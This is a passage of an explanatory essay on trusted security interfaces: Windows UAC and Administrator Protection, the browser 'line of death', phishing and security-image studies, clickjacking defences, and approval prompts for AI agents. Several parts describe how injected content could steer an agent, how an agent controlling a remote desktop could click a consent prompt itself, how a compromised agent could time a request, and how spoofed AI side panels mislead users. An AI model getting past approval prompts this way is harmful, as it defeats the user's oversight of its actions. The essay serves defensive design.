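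The mistake was to exempt programs from prompts because of who made them, even though less trusted software could still influence what they did. An agent product with a list of tools that never need approval runs a similar risk, because injected content may influence how the agent uses those tools. Whatever the right number of prompts, the way a product reduces them also matters.

Microsoft's formal position is that UAC was never meant to be a hard barrier. Russinovich calls its elevations "conveniences and not security boundaries". A security boundary, such as the separation between two people's accounts, is one that nothing may cross unless the security policy allows it. UAC doesn't qualify because an administrator's ordinary and elevated programs run under the same account and share files and settings, so malware with ordinary rights may be able to change something that an elevated program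 later reads. Because of this position, Microsoft gave UAC bypasses low priority and often left them unfixed.

However well the secure desktop protects the prompt, malware that obtains administrator rights by another route does not need to deceive anyone there.

### The accessibility exception

Before Vista, any program on the user's desktop could control another program's windows, even if that program had more rights. Vista blocked most of this by assigning programs different levels of trust and preventing less trusted programs from sending input to more trusted ones. But screen readers and on-screen keyboards work by reading and controlling other programs' windows. Without an exception, a blind administrator could not have heard what was in an elevated window, and someone who can't use a mouse might not have been able to press its buttons.

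Windows therefore has a permission called UIAccess, which lets assistive programs reach windows that other software at their level cannot. A program must request the permission, have a signature that the computer accepts, and be installed in a folder that only administrators can change. Windows grants UIAccess without a consent prompt. Google Project Zero explains in the second post that people might otherwise be unable to start the tool they need to answer prompts.

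The exception weakens isolation because these programs have unusual access, yet in UAC's original design they run in the user's account and read settings that other programs can change. Malware that takes control of one gains its access. The signature offers little protection because it identifies who made the program, not who is influencing it now. Phones and Macs have a similar problem with synthetic taps.

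When a technician connects through Windows Remote Assistance and a secure desktop prompt appears, the technician's session pauses until someone at the computer answers. Another Microsoft policy page titled *User Account Control* describes a setting that lets UIAccess programs, including Remote Assistance, move a standard user's prompts to the ordinary desktop, where the technician can answer them. The setting is off by default. Microsoft warns that enabling it makes it easier for a malicious program to intercept what passes through the prompt, and that programs able to answer such prompts must be "highly trusted".

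The person receiving help can also tick a box that lets the technician respond to prompts. But ticking it produces a prompt on the secure desktop, and a standard user doesn't have the administrator password needed to answer it. So the people most likely to need a technician can't authorise one this way. This is awkward, but it is hard to see how Windows could give technicians this access without also giving impostors some chance of getting it.

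### Administrator Protection, the planned successor

Microsoft's *Administrator protection* describes a replacement for the consent system in which Windows creates a hidden, separate account for administrative work instead of using the shared one. When the user approves a request, the program runs under that account and loses its administrator rights when it closes. No Microsoft programs are exempt from prompting. The user normally confirms with Windows Hello, the system's face, fingerprint or PIN login. Windows can also log each request with the program, the outcome and the method of confirmation. Most importantly, Microsoft calls this design a security boundary and promises to fix reported security bugs in it.

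At Microsoft's invitation, a Project Zero researcher examined the feature before release and found nine ways to gain administrator rights silently, all of which Microsoft fixed. Five stemmed from UIAccess, under which assistive programs still ran in the user's ordinary account but with high trust. This undid much of the separation the hidden account was supposed to provide, so Microsoft now runs these programs under a restricted form of the hidden account instead. Some of the nine were old UAC weaknesses that had survived because nobody had been obliged to fix them. Another resulted from five separate Windows behaviours, and the researcher found it hard to call any one of them the bug.

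The researcher considers the feature an improvement but thinks Microsoft should have granted specific rights for particular tasks. Instead, it made small changes to UAC, which carried over almost 20 years of unfixed bypasses. The criticism also applies to agents, because permission to install one named package is much easier to judge than permission to be an administrator. The stronger account boundary also doesn't make the prompt more informative. Google Project Zero notes that the program shown in the prompt doesn't necessarily correspond to the operation about to happen, and expects malware to keep getting rights by pushing users to accept.

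Microsoft included Administrator Protection in an optional update in October 2025 but had disabled it by 1 December because of an application compatibility problem. It began to return in preview versions, starting with the one in Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)* (2026), published on 6 March. By late September it was part of the year's main Windows release, but Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026) lists it as off by default, so a Windows PC still uses UAC unless someone turns Administrator Protection on.

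Microsoft seems to be acting on its promise to fix bugs in Administrator Protection. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, records a bypass of Administrator Protection published in June, with a severity of 7.8 out of 10 and a list of the Windows versions it affects. UAC bypasses generally received no such official recognition.

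Wider adoption may be harder. Microsoft advises against enabling the feature on computers that need Hyper-V, its system for running virtual machines, or the Windows Subsystem for Linux. That rules out many developers' computers, where coding agents are likely to be. The old complaint has also come back. Under a guide to the feature on a Windows forum (Brink, in *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*), one user who had briefly turned it on complained that it prompted them for opening Task Manager, and called this "way too draconian". Another replied that UAC does the same at its highest setting.

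### When an agent meets the prompt

Some agents operate a computer by reading screenshots and producing clicks and keystrokes. Microsoft's UAC documents describe no special treatment for them, so the rules for other programs presumably apply. Microsoft states that only Windows processes can access the secure desktop, and that someone must answer the prompt before the user can continue. An agent running as an ordinary program in the user's session should therefore be unable to read the prompt or press its buttons. Its work would stall, much as the remote technician's does. If the user refused, the command that needed administrator rights would fail with an error.

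This is the right behaviour for an approval prompt, and Windows achieves it without having to recognise that the program is an agent. The protection disappears if an administrator has turned off the secure desktop. It also does nothing if the agent already has administrator rights, because the programs it starts inherit them and no prompt appears. Giving an agent UIAccess would be risky because the permission is meant for assistive tools that carry out their user's wishes, whereas an agent may be carrying out instructions from a web page. If the policy for remote help were also on, the agent could answer a standard user's prompts on the ordinary desktop.

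An agent may also operate the computer from outside, through a remote desktop connection or a virtual machine's display. According to a reply under Microsoft's 2006 post, the prompt looks the same over a remote desktop connection as it does locally. Windows treats the connection's keyboard and mouse as the user's own, so an agent controlling them could see the consent prompt and click Yes. The secure desktop can keep other programs on the computer from answering, but it can't detect whether a person is using the mouse. The person would therefore have to receive and answer the request outside the connection that the agent controls.

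## Parts of the screen that web content cannot draw on

Windows can take over the whole screen for a UAC prompt because programs need administrator rights fairly rarely. A web browser would be unusable if the screen went dark every time a site requested camera access. Browser designers instead divided the window, which has to show both the browser's own controls and pages written by strangers. The browser draws the tabs, address bar, menus and buttons, together called the browser chrome. The page can draw anything in the area below, including an exact copy of the browser's own dialogs.

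### The line of death

Eric Lawrence, who worked on Internet Explorer at Microsoft, explains this boundary in *The Line of Death* (2017), on his blog text/plain. The name reflects the idea that users can safely trust what is above the line but are in trouble if they trust what is below it, but nothing on the screen marks the line.

A site also influences what appears above the line. It chooses the icon and title in its tab. The address bar shows the site's true domain name, but anyone can register a domain that includes the name of a well-known bank, and the site's owner controls the rest of the address. A trusted prompt for the weekly email would have the same limitation. Trusted software can copy the recipient's address into the prompt correctly, but an attacker may have chosen that address because it looks like the manager's.

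Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome and Edge are based, avoids letting a site explain in a permission prompt why it wants the permission. According to Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI*, well-meaning people often suggest allowing this, but an attacker could use the explanation to talk the user into agreeing. An approval prompt that includes an agent's own explanation gives the agent the same opportunity to persuade the user.

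The browser's chrome is too small to hold a whole permission prompt, so the prompt has to cover part of the page. Browsers make it overlap the line, or at least hang from it, because a page cannot draw above the line, so any box that crosses it must come from the browser. Chrome used to stress this with a small arrow pointing up from the box into the address bar. Lawrence found the arrow inconsistent and easy to overlook, and some sites began drawing their own. Chrome seemed to have dropped the arrow by version 70.

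Chromium still advises designers to place trusted controls above the line or attach them to it, though it reports that people in its own research did not understand the line well. Familiarity and visual cues such as logos and account names mattered more to them than position, but a page can copy a logo perfectly.

Other software also has a line of death, and sometimes it shows trusted messages on the untrusted side. Lawrence's example is Outlook.com, which put its notice that an email came from a trusted sender inside the area that displayed the email. Phishers added the same notice to their own messages. A chat window that shows an agent's approval prompts in the same column as the agent's text has the same weakness.

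### Full screen and pictures of windows

When a video fills the screen, it hides the browser's own interface. The browser briefly shows a bubble that says the page is in full-screen mode and explains how to leave it. According to Chromium's guidance, if an attacker could cover that bubble, no part of the screen would be trustworthy.

Windows 8 had a touch version of Internet Explorer that hid the chrome most of the time. Lawrence pleaded for a permanent badge in the corner showing the site's identity and a lock, but lost the argument. He thinks virtually all phones have the same problem because their screens are too small to reserve any space. Web apps that users install in Edge can control nearly the whole window, but he is less worried about them because someone who can persuade a user to install a malicious app can probably persuade them to do something worse.

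A page can also get around the boundary between browser chrome and page content without filling the screen. In a picture-in-picture attack, the page shows an entire fake browser window inside its own area, with an address bar and padlock. The real chrome is still at the top of the real window, but the user is looking at the imitation.

In 2007, Lawrence lost faith in the obvious defence, which is to give each person's browser a different look that an attacker can't predict. People from a large financial company had visited the Internet Explorer team with a printed screenshot of such an attack. He saw at once that it was fake, because the outer window had the glassy frame of Windows Vista and the inner one had the blue frame of Windows XP. The visitors said they had shown it to their whole information security department and nobody had been able to tell. This is only an anecdote, but a controlled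 experiment from the same year had a similar result.

### Noticing and enforcement

A padlock in the address bar protects only people who look for it. If it is missing and the user types a password anyway, the page receives the password. A page can also draw a perfect copy of the browser's camera permission prompt, but clicking Allow on the copy doesn't give the page access to the camera, because the browser counts only clicks on the prompt that it drew itself. This enforcement protects even users who don't notice that the prompt is fake.

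This is why Chromium's developers worry less about a fake permission prompt than about an attacker who can cover part of a real one, such as the name of the site that wants access. A click on the real prompt can grant that access even if the user misread the prompt.

Some sites still draw fake permission prompts. Lawrence explains that when a user clicks Block in the real prompt, the browser stops the site from asking again. A fake prompt has no such limit, so a scammer can show it again after each refusal and bring up the real one only once the user has clicked Allow in the fake. The browser still grants the permission only if the user also agrees in the real prompt, but by then the user has already agreed once.

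An agent could have the same effect without malice if it asked in the chat whether to go ahead and triggered the formal prompt only after the user said yes. The record of formal prompts would then contain very few refusals, however often the user had objected in the chat.

Enforcement cannot help once a fake has collected a reusable password, so the main defence is the user's own attention, which researchers have repeatedly tested.

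### Telling genuine windows from fakes

In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst showed 22 university students and staff 19 websites, 12 of them fake, and asked which were genuine. Participants judged 11.6 sites correctly on average, when guessing would have given about 9.5. The five who judged only by the content of the page and never looked at the browser chrome had the five lowest scores. Some of those who knew about the padlock icon wrongly trusted it more inside the page, where any website can draw one, than in the browser chrome.

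One fake PayPal page imitated the browser's address bar and security indicators, and it fooled 18 of the 22 participants. Those 18 averaged 4.5 on a five-point confidence scale, while the four who recognised the fake averaged 3.0. The most successful fake fooled 20 participants with a domain name that differed from the real one by a barely visible detail.

The participants knew they were looking for fakes, so they probably did better than they would have at home. For the same reason, as Dhamija and colleagues point out, the study cannot measure inattention. It found no sign that experience helped, but it was too small to rule out a benefit.

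*An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007) reports a controlled test of picture-in-picture windows. The 27 participants, mostly from the Seattle area, were again told to look for fakes and judged 12 sites, three of which were fake browser windows. One fake had a silver frame that matched the rest of the computer, and two had a mismatched blue frame. Participants judged the fakes genuine 63% of the time with either frame. Only three people rejected all three fakes. Two of them had tried a browser feature that the imitation lacked, and the third distrusted all pop-up windows.

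Jackson and colleagues had not told participants to watch the colour of the frame, and they thought training might help. But most participants found it hard to see that the inner window was the wrong colour, even when the researchers pointed it out afterwards. Perhaps people had stopped paying attention to window frames because so many ordinary programs have unusual ones.

The experiment also tested the green address bar that Internet Explorer 7 displayed for companies whose legal identity had passed an extra check. It didn't help people recognise the fakes. Participants who had read Microsoft's help page about it were more likely to accept both genuine and fake sites. This was because the page also described phishing warnings, and several participants expected every fake to trigger one. Users of an agent with an automatic checker might likewise trust any prompt that arrives without a warning.

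Both studies are old and small, but a much larger one supports their findings. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Shelton, Walker and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment on Chrome's display of a verified company name. Most measures of user behavior did not change when Chrome stopped showing the name. The experiment studied people's ordinary browsing, so the result does not depend on how volunteers act in a laboratory. However, it mainly concerns genuine sites and does not measure how many people would have spotted a particular fake.

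### When the expected sign is missing

Many banks once asked customers to choose a personal image, which the bank's site displayed above the password box at every login. Someone running a fake site would not know which image to show, and banks told customers not to log in if their image was missing.

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) tested how 67 customers of one bank, nearly all of them students, responded to increasingly suspicious login pages. Some played a fictional customer, some played the same role but were told that the customer cared about security, and the rest used their own accounts. As each participant did a series of small banking tasks, the researchers first removed the signs of a secure connection, then replaced the personal image with a maintenance notice, and finally put a full-page warning in front of the login page.

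| What participants saw | Entered the password, all groups | Entered it, own accounts only |
|---|---|---|
| No signs of a secure connection | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Maintenance notice instead of the personal image | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page browser warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The totals shrink because the researchers excluded participants whose behaviour they could not confirm. The column for participants who used their own accounts is the better evidence, since those who played a role behaved less securely overall than those with their own money at risk. Role-playing is a problem in many laboratory studies because it makes users look more careless than they are.

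Even so, the personal image did badly. The study included only customers who had used the feature, after turning away 11 people who did not know about it or had never used it. The participants did have some reason to trust the page, because the address bar still displayed the bank's real domain, they were using a university's computer for a university's study, and the notice offered an innocent explanation, though a real attacker can offer one too.

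The warning page worked much better than the missing image, although the two can't be compared exactly because the tasks were in a fixed order. The page interrupted people and made them choose whether to continue. Schechter and colleagues also found that the image could be harmful. One participant ignored the warning after seeing the correct image, apparently taking it as proof that everything was fine.

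Lee and Bauer, in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, worried that the classroom setting and student participants had affected the earlier result, so they ran a later study online with 482 people. This time 73% entered their password when the image was missing. That is better than 92%, but still poor for a sign whose only purpose is to stop people at that moment. More practice with the image, more money and stronger reminders about security each made no difference.

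### Imitated password boxes

In the laboratory studies, participants either knew that security was the subject or had a researcher nearby. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2012) avoided both problems in *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity*. They paid 504 online workers a dollar each to review three games on websites that seemed unconnected to the researchers. They secretly ran the third site, where they told participants that extra software was needed and displayed an imitation of the Windows or Mac OS prompt for the computer's password.

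Afterwards, 95 of the 504 admitted having typed their real password. The researchers had not collected the passwords, and they worded their questions so that people who had entered a real one would think it safest to say so. The imitations of the Windows UAC prompt worked best, getting real passwords from 57 of 192 people. When the team repeated one version of the test with 199 new participants, 41 (21%) gave a real password.

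Many of the people who didn't enter their password had not realized that the password box was fake. The researchers asked 356 people why they hadn't entered one, and let them give several reasons. Just under half thought the box was an attempt to steal their password, while 59% were worried about the software, which supposedly came from the maker of their operating system. About half didn't know which password to enter. One person said they would probably have typed the password if they had known it.

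A real UAC prompt on the secure desktop dims the whole screen. A web page can dim only its own area, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues thought that would look suspicious, so their imitation prompt didn't dim anything. It still worked on nearly a third of the people who got it. The secure desktop's isolation is as strong as before, but many users evidently don't use the dimming, its most visible sign, to tell whether they are on it.

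The workers may have trusted the university that sent them to the sites, which would make the results worse than they would be in real life. On the other hand, the imitations contained small errors that an experienced criminal could have avoided. Mac users gave up their passwords much less often, but the researchers had put more work into the Windows versions and warn against concluding that Mac users are safer.

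These 95 people would have lost nothing to an imitation that asked only for a click, so an agent's approval prompt should avoid asking for a reusable password where possible.

### Personal secrets and coloured borders

Supporters of personal images and borders reasonably argue that pages can copy any sign that looks the same on every computer, so a good sign should be one that the attacker doesn't know. Lawrence's favourite was the pet name, a private label that the user gives to a site and the browser displays on each visit. In *Trusted Paths for Browsers* (2005), Ye, Smith and Anthony proposed windows whose borders keep changing in step with a reference window that the browser controls, because a fake window can't match the timing even if it copies the colours.

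These designs make imitation harder, but they don't make people look. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues write that a shared secret works only if users recognise it, notice when it is missing and understand what its absence means. The bank customers either didn't notice that their images were missing or didn't understand what that meant, even though they had chosen the images themselves. Jackson's participants had trouble seeing the wrong colour even when someone was pointing at it. A moving border would probably be easier to see than a blue frame, but the user would still have to compare it with something while doing another task.

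The objection is weaker for people who chose a system like Qubes OS because they care about its window borders, though none of these experiments tested such users. Most people who approve an agent's emails will be more like the bank customers.

Requiring users to do something with the sign seems to help. In the Bumpy design where users copied two digits from a device, the system discarded the password if they left the digits out. Libonati and colleagues concluded that interactive signs like this protect people better than signs they only have to observe. Users have to look at the device to log in, but they can copy the digits without reading the site's name beside them. An approval prompt could have the user type part of the recipient's address from a trusted display. This would at least direct attention to the right detail, but it would be too slow for forty prompts a day.

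Bravo-Lillo and colleagues suggest combining an attention key, such as Ctrl+Alt+Del, with a personal image that appears only after the user presses the key. Users who expect the image have a reason to press the key, and they can also press it to check a screen they doubt is genuine. The researchers have no experimental evidence for this, and they argue that a short study couldn't provide any, because people would first need to use the key and image together long enough to form a habit.

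They also conclude that a trusted path is not enough if legitimate programs keep asking for the same password elsewhere. Users learn from each such request that the missing sign doesn't matter, so the operating system should forbid these requests. Similarly, if an agent product takes some approvals in a protected prompt and others through a typed "yes" in the chat, its users will learn to approve things in the chat.

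### Imitated AI side panels

Several browsers now have an AI assistant in a panel beside the page. In October 2025, the security company SquareX showed that a malicious browser extension could display a convincing copy of this panel and use it to give the user harmful advice. SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers at Risk* reports demonstrations against OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, and SquareX's *AI Sidebar Spoofing* adds that the company's tests succeeded on Brave, Edge and Firefox. SquareX sells protection against such attacks, which gives it an interest in reporting them, but the finding is what one would expect from the line of death.

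SquareX told both companies about the fake panel. Perplexity had not replied before publication, according to SC Media. OpenAI's launch announcement for Atlas had listed general safeguards, including barring its agent from running code in the browser, downloading files or installing extensions. SecurityWeek points out that these do little against a fake panel, because the user, not the real agent, carries out the bad advice. A user who follows the panel's instructions and sends the weekly report to a stranger by hand never sees an approval prompt.

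## Clickjacking and its defences on the web

In clickjacking, the user clicks the right program's real button but believes the click is for something else, whereas a fake side panel works because the user is dealing with the wrong program. For example, a page offers a free iPad and lays a social network's real "Like" button, made transparent, over the button that claims the prize. When the user clicks to claim the prize, the network receives a genuine Like from a logged-in user. The general name for this kind of attack, on or off the web, is UI redressing.

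### A real click with the wrong meaning

*Busting Frame Busting* (Rydstedt, Bursztein and colleagues, 2010) points out that clickjacking requires the user to have logged in to the real site, and that it can continue until that session expires. Checking the address before typing a password does not prevent clickjacking because, unlike in phishing, where the user must type a secret into a fake site, the attacker never asks for one.

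Clickjacking resembles cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site, along with the cookies that identify the user. Forgery doesn't require the user to click anything on the other site. Sites can prevent it by putting a secret value in their own forms and refusing requests without it, since the hostile page can't read the value. This defence doesn't stop clickjacking, because the user clicks on the real form, which includes the secret value.

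A 2002 bug report for Mozilla's browser raised the problem of transparent frames. Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman named clickjacking in 2008. Grossman told CGISecurity (2008) that they had found it about a year and a half earlier, and had since heard that browser makers had known about it since 2002. According to iTnews' *"Clickjacking" poses major web threat*, they held back one example at a conference in New York, an attack on an Adobe product, because Adobe wanted more time to fix it. Hansen said in Computerworld's *FAQ* that only the browser makers could fix the problem at scale. He was largely right, although websites first tried to fix it themselves.

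### Three conditions for a click to count

Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues (2012), in *Clickjacking*, argue that every version of the attack shows the user a sensitive control out of context. They propose that a click should count only if three conditions hold:

- The user can see the whole of the real control.
- The user can see the real pointer.
- The user has had time to understand what is there.

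According to the W3C, which sets web standards, the most common form of clickjacking is covering a trusted dialogue. This breaks the first condition even if the button stays visible. For example, an attacker can cover the recipient and amount on a payment form but leave the Pay button visible. Users who click it know they are paying, but not whom or how much.

The second condition fails when a page draws a false pointer. This trick helped persuade Microsoft to move its permission prompts to the secure desktop. In the keyboard version, the user believes they are typing in one box while the keystrokes go to another.

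The third condition is necessary because people take a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change on the screen. If a button appears under the pointer just before the user clicks, it receives a click meant for whatever was there before. Huang and colleagues compare this to a race condition, a software bug in which a program checks something and then uses it after it has changed, though here the user does the checking.

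They exclude social engineering. If a page surrounds a plainly visible Like button with pictures from a charity, the user may misunderstand what they are liking, but they see the button and intend to click it.

### Keeping a page out of other people's frames

Browsers let one page display another site's page inside a rectangle called a frame, which is how maps and videos often appear on other sites. The original clickjacking attacks put the victim's site in a frame, so the first defences tried to stop other sites from framing it.

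The first defences were scripts that checked whether the page was in a frame and, if it was, usually replaced the outer page with their own. Rydstedt and colleagues found such scripts on 14% of the 500 most popular sites and on six of the top ten, and could get around all of them. The scripts ran inside the hostile page's frame, and browsers at the time gave the outer page several ways to disable them or stop them from replacing it. Rydstedt told eWEEK that finding the scripts in the sites' compressed code had been harder than breaking them. Almost none of the sites protected their mobile versions, many of which accepted the same login.

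As a stopgap, Rydstedt and colleagues suggested a script that hides the whole page until it has confirmed that the page isn't in a frame. They didn't claim it was unbreakable, but an attacker who disables the script gets a blank page. An approval prompt could likewise keep its Allow button inactive until every check has succeeded.

Internet Explorer 8 introduced a better defence, X-Frame-Options, an instruction that a site sends with a page to stop browsers displaying it in another site's frame. The browser enforces the rule, so the hostile page has no script to disable. Other browsers soon adopted it, but in 2010 only three of the 500 sites used it. Sites had to send it with every page, and the original version did not let them list other sites that could frame them. The frame-ancestors rule, part of a broader standard called Content Security Policy, lets them do so. It has largely replaced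 X-Frame-Options, though many sites still send both.

Framing rules also protected the personal login images that banks and Yahoo used. Without these rules, a hostile site could have displayed the correct image by loading the real login page in a frame.

Browsers don't send SameSite cookies when they load a site inside another site's page. The framed site therefore loads as if the user were logged out, and a hijacked click can do little. Chrome treats cookies this way by default, which protects sites whose developers have never thought about clickjacking.

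These defences don't protect a Like button, which has to work inside other sites' pages and recognise the user there. Listing the permitted sites would mean listing much of the web. Framing rules also don't apply when a hostile page opens the real site in a separate window.

Chromium now describes clickjacking as "mostly under control on the web", but says nobody has tackled it systematically for the browser's own prompts, many of which remain vulnerable. A machine-written entry from OffSeq (2026) lists a clickjacking flaw in Chrome's downloads interface that Google fixed in September 2026.

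### Checking what is really on the screen

The browser can check whether the user could see a control that must appear in other sites' pages. ClearClick, part of the Firefox extension NoScript, compared the clicked item as it appeared on the page with the same item drawn on its own. It had to treat every frame from another site as sensitive, so it raised false alarms and then asked users to confirm their clicks.

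Huang and colleagues' own defence, InContext, makes the same comparison but only for controls that a site has marked as sensitive. It gets its picture of the screen from the operating system, so it also captures anything other programs have drawn on top. If the pictures differ, the browser cancels the click. In their prototype, the check added at most about 30 milliseconds to a click, too little for most people to notice.

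The W3C based a draft standard on InContext. Chrome has shipped part of the idea as IntersectionObserver v2, which lets an embedded page check whether anything is covering one of its elements or whether an effect such as transparency has altered it. The site has to run this check itself and decide how to handle a click on a hidden button.

Chrome also discards clicks on a frame from another site that has recently moved, because the user probably didn't mean to click on it. From 2019 it did this only for frames that used IntersectionObserver v2. *Web-Facing Change PSA* (Zager, 2023) announced that from version 121 it would apply to all frames from other sites, whether or not they had asked for protection. Legitimate sites with unstable layouts may lose some intended clicks as a result.

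### How often the tricks worked

Huang and colleagues tested the second and third conditions on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They paid 25 cents for a one-minute task, didn't mention security beforehand, and used harmless copies of the real buttons. They analysed results from 2,064 people, each of whom faced one combination of attack and defence.

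| What the attack took away | What the click would have granted | No defence | With defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight of the real pointer | Use of the webcam | 43% | 16% when the page couldn't change the pointer; 4% when the area around the prompt froze as the pointer came near |
| Time to understand | Access to a Google account | 47% | 2% with a delay of 250 milliseconds; 0% when the pointer had to enter the window from outside |
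| Both | A Facebook Like | 92% | 16% with these defences combined; 4% with a further half-second delay after the pointer entered |

The webcam figure probably understates the danger, because the attack worked only on people who tried to skip an advertisement, and only about half did in a comparison group that faced no attack. 5% of that group allowed webcam access anyway, so the best defence reduced the attack's success rate to roughly what curiosity or accident would produce. The team simulated these defences for the experiment, and the working prototype of InContext had no pointer protection.

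The Google page in the second test used X-Frame-Options. That made no difference, because the page appeared in its own window.

The Facebook row counts only people who clicked the first time their pointer reached the button. Many others noticed the button, moved around it for several seconds and then clicked. If they are included, the attack succeeded on about 61% of people even with the strongest defences in the table. These people were playing a game that rewarded fast clicking, and many seem to have clicked the Like button on purpose so they could keep playing.

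One group played the same game without clickjacking. The Like button appeared, fully visible, as the next thing to click, and 98% clicked it. When a webcam permission button appeared instead, 97% clicked it. Huang and colleagues had designed the game to get people used to ignoring button labels, but the results still surprised them. Anthropic's testers, who refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, may have picked up the same habit from ordinary approval prompts.

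### How long a button should wait

Firefox was early to make people wait before they could press the button that installs an add-on. Chromium recommends ignoring input for half a second after a small dialog appears and for about three seconds after a full-page warning appears. Delays annoy people because the button looks ready but does nothing.

Delays also stop working if the user keeps clicking. In *Tricking Johnny into Granting Web Permissions* (2020), Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and Nierstrasz had 120 engineering and computing students play a fast-clicking game, during which the browser's real camera prompt appeared. Of the 40 students in each group, 38 allowed the camera in Chrome on Android and 29 in Safari on a Mac, neither of which had a delay. In Chrome on a Mac, which had a short delay, 19 did. The browsers also differed in button size and position, so the delay alone doesn't explain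 the gap between the two desktop results.

A delay of 250 milliseconds had stopped nearly every attack in the Google test. The results probably differ because a double-click is over in a fraction of a second, whereas someone playing a clicking game is still clicking when the delay ends. Chrome's developers changed the desktop version after hearing from the researchers. If a prompt appears while the user is clicking, Chrome now ignores all clicks until the user has paused for a second. Hazhirpasand and colleagues didn't test the new rule, but it addresses the weakness they found.

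Around the turn of 2025, a security researcher disclosed a double-click attack that works despite framing rules and SameSite cookies, and demonstrated it against Salesforce, Slack and Shopify accounts. The user double-clicks on something harmless, and the second click lands on a genuine permission page that they have had no time to read, which violates the third condition. The researcher said that nearly every site was vulnerable by default but gave no count. The idea was older than the publicity suggested, since Huang and colleagues had measured a similar attack in 2012.

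The proposed fix is to keep a site's sensitive buttons inactive until the user moves the mouse or uses the keyboard on that page. Dropbox, Stripe and GitHub already did something similar. In 2012, a rule requiring the pointer to enter the window from outside stopped all the double-click attacks. The proposed fix resembles that rule but is weaker, because a slight movement of the hand may be enough to activate the buttons.

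### Visible and still unnoticed

All three conditions concern what the user could have seen. In *Clickjacking Revisited*, Akhawe, He and colleagues (2014) tested whether visibility is enough to prevent clickjacking, using five games designed around known limits of human perception. The games tried to trick players into clicking a Like button that had been fully visible for at least a second, longer than the draft W3C standard required by default. They succeeded with 20% to 99% of players, depending on the game.

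One game kept players' attention on another part of the screen, and 55% clicked the button without meaning to. The least successful game, at 20%, trained players in a sequence of movements, which they then carried out before noticing what had changed. A person can begin a movement before understanding what is on the screen, and may be unable to cancel it in time.

The percentages may be too high. Akhawe and colleagues excluded players who said afterwards that they had clicked on purpose, leaving 388 of 568 players. But they used the same questions as Huang and colleagues, who had found that some people's answers contradicted the record of their mouse movements. Some players who clicked deliberately may therefore still have been counted. Even so, 20% would be a high failure rate for an approval prompt for sending email or moving money.

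Akhawe and colleagues considered most of the known defences and found few that would work. Darkening the background doesn't help if an attacker has used the same effect earlier in a game to get people used to it. Requiring the pointer to rest on the button doesn't help if the game already keeps it there. They thought the best option was a second click to confirm in a place the user can't predict. Facebook already asked for a second click, but only when it suspected fraud, presumably because asking everyone would have put people off.

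### Password managers that draw inside the page

Many password managers are browser extensions that insert a small menu into a web page, offering to fill in the user's details. In August 2025, the researcher Marek Tóth showed that a hostile page could exploit this menu to steal the user's data. According to The Hacker News (2025), a single click anywhere on such a page could give away card details, personal data or logins, including the one-time codes meant to protect an account if someone steals the password.

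The first condition fails because the menu becomes part of the page, so the page's scripts can change anything in it, for example by making it invisible while it still accepts clicks. Framing rules don't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to put another site in a frame.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple Password Managers Vulnerable to Clickjacking Attacks* (2025) confirmed the problem in October. The centre, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, had notified seven password manager makers, including Apple, Bitwarden, Dashlane and LastPass. It listed the status of all seven as unknown and had no statements from them, so the note doesn't show how many products were still vulnerable. It advised users to install updates and consider limiting autofill, and said that website developers, makers and users all had to act.

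That is reasonable advice for now, but the most effective remedy is for the makers to ask for confirmation in a window that the browser draws outside the page, where the page's scripts can't reach it. This would add a click and be less convenient for the user. The makers of an extension that lets an agent work in the browser face the same choice. If they put its approval prompt inside the page that the agent is reading, whoever wrote that page can hide the prompt or cover part of it.

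### An approval prompt in the middle of a sentence

Suppose the user is writing a document when the agent asks to email the weekly report. The prompt appears in front of the document, with Allow already selected, just as the user presses Enter to start a new paragraph. The email goes out, and the user may have seen only a flicker.

This can happen without an attacker. Injected content can influence when an agent calls the email tool, but probably not to within a fraction of a second. A compromised agent that can run its own programs could time the request much more precisely. A prompt that is safe against that agent will also prevent accidents, which are probably far more common.

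To meet the first condition, the software guarding the mail account should accept a click on Allow only when the whole request is visible, including every recipient and attachment. Checking only that the button is visible would miss the covered payment form. A blind-copy recipient that the user would have to scroll to see should count as hidden, even if no other window covers it.

The second condition is that a prompt that appears while someone is typing should leave the text cursor in the document, so that the user has to move to the prompt deliberately before any key can answer it. It should never preselect Allow. Chromium gives the same advice because a page can get someone to press Enter repeatedly and then bring up a dialog.

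To meet the third condition, the prompt should ignore input for at least half a second, and for longer if the user is still typing or clicking. The wait should restart whenever the request changes or something covering the prompt moves away. This matters most when several requests are waiting, because if the next prompt appears where the last one was, a double-click on the first Allow approves both. At forty prompts a day, a half-second wait adds 20 seconds, far less than an attention key would.

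These checks have to run outside the agent's control, or they could fail as the anti-framing scripts did.

A second click in a different place would add protection, but it is better kept for rare and serious actions. If every email needed two clicks, users would probably learn to make both clicks as a single movement.

Some mistaken clicks will still get through. In *Attacker Techniques* (2024), Eric Lawrence recommends making it easy for people to review and undo their security decisions. Only eight of the 120 students in the camera experiment knew how to withdraw the permission they had given. An email can't be recalled once sent, but the mail software could hold it for a minute after approval and show that it is waiting. This would give the user in the middle of a sentence time to notice and stop it.

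## Overlays and synthetic taps on mobile permission prompts

When an Android app needs the camera, it requests access from the operating system, which shows a dialog naming the app and the permission. The operating system supplies the wording and buttons, and the app receives only the user's choice. As with a browser's camera prompt, tapping Allow on a copy of the dialog grants nothing. But a web page can draw only in its own part of the browser window, whereas Android has long let one app draw over another.

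### Why apps may cover each other

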